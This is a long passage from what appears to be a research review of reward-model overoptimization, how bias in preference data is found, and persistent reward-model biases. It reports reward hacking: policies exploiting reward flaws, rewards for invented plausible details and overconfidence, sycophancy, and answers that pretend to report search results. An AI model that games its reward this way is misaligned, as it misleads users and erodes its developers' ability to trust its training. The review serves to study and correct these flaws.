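Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers yields less quality than the score promises, but never less than before. A fall requires something worse, such as rare answers that the reward model badly overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. A good answer has quality 0.9 and score 0.62,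 a mediocre one quality 0.6 and score 0.48, and a poor one quality 0.4 and score 0.64. The reference model gives the good and mediocre answers 49% of the time each and the poor one only 2%. Applying the formula for the KL-penalized optimum to these numbers gives the following:

| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Poor answer | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
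| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Training first replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, as it should. It then slowly replaces the good answer with the poor one for a gain of 0.02 in score. Raters could have done little to prevent this, since 96% of pairs drawn from the reference model don't include the poor answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards based on rubrics, that the reward's accuracy among the best answers matters rather than its average accuracy.

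True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization pressure on an imperfect reward grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that under best-of-N and related methods, true quality has at most one turning point as the pressure grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Measuring quality only at the end of training can't distinguish these cases, so developers need to judge it at several levels of pressure.

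Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fit the reinforcement-learning formula for it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

How far one can safely push depends on the amount of preference data, though only weakly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They derived that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

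$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence from the reference model. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, further optimization brings no gain and may do harm. Taken at face value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles the distance that it pays to go. In their experiments the peak gold score followed the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well. The result held when they made the gold model's choices noisy, reversing about a third of them. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they have not yet tested the rule on a trained policy or on human raters.

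It helps more to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model compared new answers from the latest policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model before optimizing again. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the newest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The models were small, and the policy had 410 million parameters.

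When accuracy falls as reward rises, the cause may be a bad reward rather than too much optimization. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a recent case outside the gold-model setup, in which a model was trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 other questions, 141 answers that were right before training were wrong after it, and 4 went from wrong to right. Answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. But the correlation between reward and accuracy was near zero for most of the run, which fits a reward that was a poor guide from the start better than a policy that gradually found the reward's weak spots.

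### What the base model and the sampled answers contribute

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's traits come from that model rather than from the raters or the policy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models keep some of the original model's preferences. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from Meta's Llama and one from Google's Gemma. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based one to variants of "Love".

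Across ten leading reward models and 27 prompts asking for the greatest thing or something similar, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negative prompts, such as those asking for the worst thing, the difference reversed, as one would expect if the two groups have different values. The original language models showed the same pattern in their word probabilities before any preference training. The pattern probably persists because ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers contain little evidence about freedom and love, so the Bradley-Terry loss does little to move the reward model from its starting point.

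More data narrows the gap but doesn't reliably close it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Mostly closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000. In another team's Llama- and Gemma-based models, the gap remained after more than 630,000, though that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

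A preference inherited from the base model looks like misgeneralization when one compares the reward model with raters, but searching the preference data would not reveal its cause. One can detect it by starting from a different base model and training a second reward model on the same comparisons. If the reward gap for the trait changes substantially, the base model contributes to that gap. Christian and colleagues tested only replies of a single word or word fragment, and they did not train policies on these rewards.

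The answers that raters compare can also introduce a trait. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that RLHF can amplify a feature that raters don't favor if it tends to appear in the better answers the model samples. Jargon in the Skywork data may be a mild, naturally occurring example.

Something similar can happen when the answers come from several models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, leaving each comparison out of the training data for five of them. Which model had written an answer was among the strongest predictors of how the reward models scored a pair. When raters had preferred an answer from a generally less popular model, the reward models not trained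 on that comparison did much worse on it. The reward models had learned to recognize the style of popular models and used it as a stand-in for quality.

A July 2026 report that reward models learn which lab wrote an answer comes from a paper by Verhoeven and colleagues, who tracked individual models, not labs. A policy trained on such a reward might pick up the mannerisms of whichever models the raters liked. In a second dataset, one model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a shortcut.

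| Source of the trait | Telltale sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful rater preference | Fresh raters choose the version with the trait on counterfactual pairs, about as strongly as the reward model does | Change the raters' instructions or penalize the trait in the reward |
| Reward model misgeneralization | The reward model favors the trait more than fresh raters do on the same pairs | Add counterfactual pairs in which the trait loses |
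| Policy exploitation | Reward rises while rater approval falls, and the two disagree only about the trained policy's answers | Collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, or stop earlier |
| Base model | Reward models trained on the same comparisons from different base models disagree about the trait | Add many more comparisons that bear on the trait, or change the base model |
| Sampled answers | Answers with the trait win in the preference data, but raters don't favor it on counterfactual pairs | Add comparisons in which good answers lack the trait |

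## How can the patterns in a preference dataset be found?

The simplest way to learn whether raters' choices favor a trait is to take the pairs in which only one answer has the trait and calculate how often raters chose that answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for lists and jargon in the Skywork comparisons.

Counting how often answers with a feature win can make raters seem to prefer that feature when they actually prefer another. Suppose raters care only about length and choose the longer answer 60% of the time. In 1,000 pairs where only one answer agrees with the user, the agreeing answer is longer in 800 and shorter in 200. It wins 480 of the 800 and 80 of the 200, or 56% overall. Logistic regression avoids this mistake by predicting the winner from several differences between the answers at once. In this example, agreement doesn't improve the prediction once length is included,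 so its coefficient is zero.

Sharma and colleagues ran such a regression on 23 named features. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a related method on answers to scientific questions and found that people prefer more diverse citations but fewer of them. Both teams had to name the features beforehand, but few people would think to look for some of the strong patterns. In one dataset, for example, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost about two-thirds of their pairs.

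### Features that nobody named in advance

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found the sustainability pattern with a method that needs no list of features. An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair, the method subtracts answer B's list from answer A's. The answers are labeled A and B at random, so the order of subtraction doesn't reveal which one won.

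The 1,536 differences are too many for a person to interpret, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small neural network must rebuild each pair's differences from 32 numbers called features, only about four of which may be nonzero for any pair. Because so few may be nonzero, each feature tends to stand for one recognizable way answers differ, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

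A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the two answers in each pair differ. To check the description, a smaller model marks which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs, and the researchers correlate these marks with the feature's values. They keep a description only if the correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress many numbers into a few, only about 5 did. Still, the average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the pairs they were based on.

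The raters' choices enter only now. For each feature $j$, the researchers fit

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted numbers. The term $\gamma\ell$ absorbs whatever length explains. With length held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in $z_j$ multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{\beta_j}$. Movva and colleagues also report the result as a difference in win rate between having more of the feature and having less of it. A difference of +10 points means that the answer with the feature wins about 55% of the time, the same slight tilt that could turn into a strong habit in the Great Wall example.

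### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues define a dataset's measurable preferences as the features on which its paired answers differ. Its expressed preferences are the ones that also predict which answer the raters chose.

A large dataset can still contain no information about a trait. Suppose that whenever a prompt contains a false belief, both answers correct the user. No pair then contains both an agreeing answer and a correcting one, so a million more comparisons like these wouldn't help us learn whether raters favor agreement. A reward model trained on this data will still give agreeing answers some score, but that score will come from the base model or from features that did vary between the answers, such as warmth.

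The patterns that can be found in a preference dataset depend on the answers people were asked to compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people nearly the same instructions, asking them to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers at a time under instructions to reflect diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about many of the value differences that Community Alignment measures.

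Finding measurable preferences doesn't require raters' choices, so a developer can do it before paying anyone to compare answers. If the candidate answers never differ on the trait of interest, the developer can generate new ones that do.

### How much the features account for

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features matter by predicting raters' choices from the features alone and comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They scored predictions by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features scored an average of 0.672 across five datasets, and the reward model averaged 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

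Results on individual datasets varied widely around that average. The features achieved 93% of the improvement on Chatbot Arena's votes but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters of HH-RLHF may therefore have favored traits that this method doesn't find.

Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use those explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The 33.3% suggests that the judge accepted some loose matches, but the difference is large.

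The embeddings cover the answers but not the prompt, so they can't directly represent whether an answer agrees with the user, which limits the method's ability to detect sycophancy. Adding the prompt helped little on average, though including its interactions with the answers raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. This would probably have excluded the Great Wall question.

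The traits that people prefer in an answer vary across datasets. Movva and colleagues compared datasets by having a language model mark 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Jokes and an informal tone made an answer more likely to win on Reddit, where upvotes decide the winner, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model. The opposing preferences may then cancel out, or the reward model may learn to apply each preference to text that resembles the dataset it came from.

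Even within one dataset, raters can disagree with the average preference. Community Alignment's raters strongly favored lists over paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

The same method works when language models make the choices. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three models judge about 27,700 pairs of answers. All three preferred answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes to answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while humans tended to prefer the opposite.

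Wedgwood and colleagues also measured how much predictive power is lost by using readable features. The sparse autoencoder gave 18 features with reliable descriptions and predicted the models' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. A neural network trained directly on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features extracted from it had reliable descriptions. Much of what decides a comparison can therefore be learned from the text but is hard to put into words.

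### Written principles

Another approach is to ask a language model to explain the choices, without using embeddings. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to compress a dataset into a short list of written principles, or constitution, that a language model can use to reconstruct the raters' choices. This reverses Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model uses them to judge answers.

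The Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm shows a language model one comparison at a time, with the winner marked, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, either voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

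To test a finished list of principles, researchers give it to a language model and measure how often the model picks the same answers as the raters on new pairs. Findeis and colleagues did this with comparisons from AlpacaEval, a public evaluation set, after reversing every choice. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list derived from 65 comparisons. The list did not improve agreement with the original choices, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences. The test is therefore least informative about ordinary preferences, since a language model can reproduce them whether or not the principles are right.

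The votes on each principle can be used on their own to look for biases. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the answer that emphasizes neutrality over providing information. Where it applied, it matched 58% of the choices in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. After controlling for length and the method's other features, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The latter's principles were broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and did not include the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of these principles remained significant in a regression that included all the features from both methods, so each method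 found patterns that the other missed.

### Which comparisons are responsible?

The methods so far describe a dataset as a whole. An influence function estimates the effect of a single comparison. In principle one could measure that effect by retraining the reward model without the comparison, but this would take as many training runs as there are records. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate it for a reward model by computing

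$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$$

Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $d_i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each of the reward model's parameters. $H$ is the curvature matrix of the training loss. Multiplying the comparison's gradient by $-H^{-1}$ gives the direction in which the parameters would move if this comparison counted slightly more. Multiplying the result by the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, the loss on a separate validation set, gives the effect of that movement on that loss. A positive value means the comparison makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

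The analyst directs the search by choosing the validation set. To find comparisons that push a reward model toward agreement, the analyst would use validation pairs in which a good correction is preferred to an agreeing answer. The formula also works for any other single number computed from the reward model, so the reward gap could replace the validation loss.

Min and colleagues tested the method by planting errors in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They reversed about 7% of the choices to favor longer answers in one experiment and about 4% to favor more sycophantic answers in another. A randomly chosen reversed comparison had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The method worked with as few as 50 validation pairs, but they had to resemble the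 training data. With validation pairs from another dataset, the result for length fell to 62%.

People reviewed the 100 comparisons in the original data that scored worst on a validation set favoring short answers. They judged 47 of them mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. They judged 38 of the worst-scoring comparisons correct, so the scores are better suited to choosing comparisons for review than to deleting them automatically.

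A slight tilt in raters' choices is harder to locate than a planted error. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 55 of 100 pairs where only one answer does, nothing identifies which five choices are the excess over an even split, and each of the 55 may be a defensible judgment. An influence function can rank the 55 by how strongly they push the reward model toward agreement, but there is no separate batch of faulty choices for it to find.

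Most of the computation goes into the gradients. Min and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as their reward model. Although they trained only a small set of added parameters, the gradient of one comparison takes up 160 megabytes, so storing 100,000 of them would take 16 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, which took 11.1 hours for all 100,000, and then computed all the influence scores in 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours. The compressed gradients can be reused, so searching for a different trait requires new gradients only for its validation set.

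Influence scores take much longer to compute without such shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed about 10 hours for 5,000 comparisons and a 1-billion-parameter model trained by DPO, but five minutes for a rougher score that needs no gradients. They also found that the same comparison can help one model and harm another. An influence score computed on one reward model may therefore not hold for a different reward model trained on the same data.

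If a flagged comparison causes a trait, removing it and retraining should weaken the trait. Results of this test are mixed. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed the 10% of comparisons that their influence scores rated most harmful. The reward model's accuracy rose by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had more success with a single behavior. During DPO training, the open model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. The researchers found the comparisons responsible using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. Filtering out those comparisons and retraining significantly reduced the behavior. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that probes perform about as well as influence functions and run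 more than ten times faster.

Success on one behavior may not carry over to others. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from a later OLMo model by filtering its supervised fine-tuning data, which contains no comparisons. They used probes, a language-model judge and a form of influence function to pick the 10% or 25% of examples most responsible for each behavior. Removing those examples was generally no better than removing random ones, except for refusals. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less. They suspect that the model had acquired many of these behaviors before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. Such behaviors would correspond to traits that a reward model or policy inherits from its base model.

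### Correlates of choices, not reasons

These methods all find features that correlate with winning, but none establishes why a rater chose an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than the answers they competed against. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that raters were probably rejecting irrelevant content, since sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left.

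A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalize sustainability itself, because the dataset has few prompts where it is relevant, such as a request for a low-carbon itinerary. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their constitutions, because several may explain the same choices equally well.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for how few pairs can separate two correlated attributes. Suppose the true reward is a weighted average of two attributes, say agreement and warmth, with unknown weights, and raters always choose the answer with the higher reward. If one answer is both more agreeable and warmer, it wins whatever the weights are, so the choice gives no information about them. Only pairs in which one answer is more agreeable and the other is warmer can help. If both attributes follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$,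 the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

When two attributes are uncorrelated, half of all pairs are informative because the attributes favor different responses. That share falls to 14% at a correlation of 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99. A few careless choices among those pairs can then change which attribute the reward model appears to favor. Adding counterfactual pairs helps much faster than collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

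The raters' reasons matter less for predicting what a policy will learn from the same data, since it can learn any feature that correlated with their choices. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model to measure which features were more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model on the comparisons with DPO and measured how its answers changed. The differences between chosen and rejected answers explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed.

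When Bhalla and colleagues looked for effects specific to one type of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because a type often made up only about 0.1% of the data. These narrower predictions still identified behavior that an overall count could miss. On speculative physics questions, for example, the trained model was more likely to adopt the user's framing when it should have corrected it. The test prompts came from the preference dataset itself, so the close match doesn't show how well the method predicts behavior on prompts unlike those in the data.

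## How can one find out what a reward model rewards?

Patterns in the preference data show what a reward model could have learned, but the model may have missed some of them and may have kept other preferences from its base model. A reward model outputs a score with no explanation, but researchers can have it score as many answers as they like, including answers written to test a single idea.

### Why comparing averages misleads

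The simplest test is to sort answers by whether they have a trait and compare the average scores. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can go wrong. If the negative texts in a collection contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will still give the positive texts a higher average score, and collecting more texts won't remove the error.

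The plain difference still has a use. For answers to one prompt it is the reward gap, which under weak optimization pressure determines how training changes the trait. If a policy's agreeing answers are also warmer, a reward for warmth will make agreement more common. But a developer who responded by training the reward model against agreement would be correcting the wrong preference. Finding the right one requires counterfactual pairs. The average score difference on such pairs is the attribute's bias strength:

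$$\text{bias strength} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big]$$

The average runs over many prompts and answers.

### Rewriting the answer twice

Researchers usually make these pairs by asking a language model to rewrite an answer and change nothing but the attribute. The model tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever they had asked for. Their remedy, the RATE protocol, is to rewrite the answer twice and leave the original out of the comparison. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute, the measured effect is

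$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ a rewrite with it. An answer that lacks the attribute goes through the same steps in the opposite order. Both compared texts have then been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects cancel. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites for the same reason.

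To test the protocol, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from the plain comparison and the single rewrite became less accurate, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

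The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same in both directions, and the score must be the sum of one part for the attribute and another for the side effects. The first assumption probably fails for sycophancy. A rewriter told to endorse the claim about the Great Wall may also make the answer warmer, and one told to correct it may make the answer more curt. If the warmth raises the score by 0.3 and the curtness lowers it by 0.1, RATE will overestimate the reward for agreement by 0.4. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model scores lists higher only in long answers and the rewriter lengthens everything.

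The wording of the rewriting instruction also matters, because "make this more helpful" and "add relevant information" produce different edits and so measure different attributes. Reber and colleagues could judge the quality of their rewrites only by reading them.

On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with a newer one whose developers had tried to remove its biases. RATE showed less improvement on length than the plain comparison did, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

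The method is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews, but it measures only the attributes someone thought to test. Reber and colleagues also did not examine how the measured effects carry over to a policy.

### Searching for biases automatically

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the attributes. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and had a language model write user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

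The researchers then gave another language model several answers to one prompt, with their scores, and asked it to suggest attributes that might explain the scores. They had reversed the scores so that bad answers scored high, which encouraged the model to name flaws. They grouped similar suggestions and started with 64 candidates per topic.

In each of five rounds, a rewriter added each candidate attribute to sampled answers. The pipeline computed the attribute's bias strength and had a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between the versions with and without it. The pipeline kept the attributes that best combined a high reward with a low win rate with the judge, and a language model proposed four variations of each for the next round. An attribute counted as a bias if its bias strength was positive and the judge chose the version with it less than half the time.

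The researchers applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics remained after the search, a statistical check and a manual review. On new prompts, with rewriters from three companies, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest find was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The pipeline first proposed typos as an attribute because one sampled answer contained a typo. The reward model penalized typos, but variations on the attribute led to repeated words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces. In the round that produced it, the triple-spaced version scored 0.41 higher on average, while the judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs. The preference usually appeared on other conversational topics too.

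For questions about events that never happened, one attribute the search found was invented quotations from officials. The researchers then tested a broader attribute, specific false details that sound plausible. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in 16% of pairs. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a reward may help explain why language models become more convincing during RLHF.

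Some preferences depend on the prompt. Skywork-V2-8B favored lists when users asked for how-to guides but not on a broad mixture of prompts, so an average over all prompts would not have shown this.

To see what the search might overlook, the researchers planted biases by adding a fixed bonus to the scores of answers that had section headers, lists or an opening such as "Sure". The language model could suggest the right attribute even when random noise nearly hid the bonus. It did much worse when almost none or almost all of the sampled answers had the attribute. The test covered only the first round of suggestions, with ten trials per condition. Later rounds can reach rarer attributes, as they did with triple spaces. With the same number of candidates, five rounds found more than one large round, though the researchers ran each version only once.

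The rewrites are a weak point. Few original answers had the attribute, so to save money Wang and colleagues usually compared a rewritten answer with the original. As a result, the rewriter's side effects don't cancel as they do in RATE. They told the rewriter to leave existing mistakes alone and used three rewriters to guard against the quirks of any one, but a habit common to all three would still affect the comparison. This matters little for triple spaces and more for attributes such as "employs cognitive psychology technical vocabulary".

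Relying on a judge model instead of people is a bigger limitation. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by their conspiracy beliefs, which some raters might well like. The search also can't find preferences that the judge shares, and the definition of bias misses cases where the reward model exaggerates a preference that raters do have. In the earlier example, raters chose the agreeing version 55% of the time and the scores implied 70%, but a judge that matched the raters would not flag agreement as a bias. The candidates still need testing with raters.

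Not every reward model bias will reach a policy. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a policy would be unlikely to produce them during training, whatever their reward. But 15% of the sampled answers about made-up events already pretended to report the results of a search, so training could amplify that behavior.

### Scoring every possible word

One can avoid rewriting errors by having the reward model score every possible answer of a certain kind. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for one-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, and later used the same search in their study of inherited values. Each of ten reward models scored every token in its vocabulary (128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as a reply to the question about the greatest thing ever.

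The bottom of the ranking was often more revealing than the top. Of two reward models from one developer, the Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters rejected, so the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which may be left over from the base model's training to predict text.

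They checked the rankings against a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. They had the models score the site's items, many several words long. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors and 0.55 among the models.

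Raters almost never compare one-word answers, so scoring them shows how a reward model generalizes to unfamiliar text. The scores can reveal an association that is hard to see in ordinary answers, but they don't measure how much it affects the score of a full paragraph. A low score for a word also doesn't show that a policy would avoid the topic.

### Looking inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, can also break down a reward model's internal activations into features. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on a 7-billion-parameter reward model and looked for the features that moved its score most. They got high scores by writing answers that contained some of the highly rewarded features, but this did not work for others, such as famous names. The features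 also did not fully explain the differences in reward.

A comment on the post notes an advantage of using the features over only rewriting answers. Someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final punctuation without noticing, and the features can show that the edit changed something else that affects the reward. In a separate comment, a reader called the features superficial, citing a penalty for web addresses.

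In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model, then tested those features by corrupting and cleaning the preference data. Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable features with an autoencoder, but this was less successful than their search.

The usual mistake is to name a feature after what one hoped to find. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) showed this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, which studied a language model's reasoning, not a reward model. They trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward reasoning, and its features separated the two well. But the features mostly tracked whether the solution was finished, not whether the reasoning was good, because three simple cues (length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed final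 answer) separated the texts with an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones.

### Biases that persist in strong reward models

The survey by Fein and colleagues shows how much bias remains in reward models after developers try to remove known biases. The researchers tested four recent models near the top of RewardBench 2 and an older one built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often, so padding sometimes made them prefer the wrong answer.

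All five also rewarded overconfidence. Given two wrong answers, they preferred the direct one to the one that began "I'm not entirely sure".

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without help, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still gave it the highest score 24% to 63% of the time. The model from the Allen Institute for AI followed the user 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong.

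Their repair starts from the reward model's last internal activations, a list of numbers $h$ from which its final layer computes the score. They average $h$ over examples with the bias, subtract the average over examples without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, and they remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction entirely. The repair reduced the length and overconfidence biases, and applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

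The direction can also carry useful information. One test measured whether the reward models preferred answers labeled with high confidence when those answers were correct. Removing the direction fully raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. For sycophancy, no removal strength worked well, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

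Fein and colleagues tested the length repair with best-of-64 on new mathematics questions, where average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train a policy on the repaired models.

### Do the repairs reach a policy?

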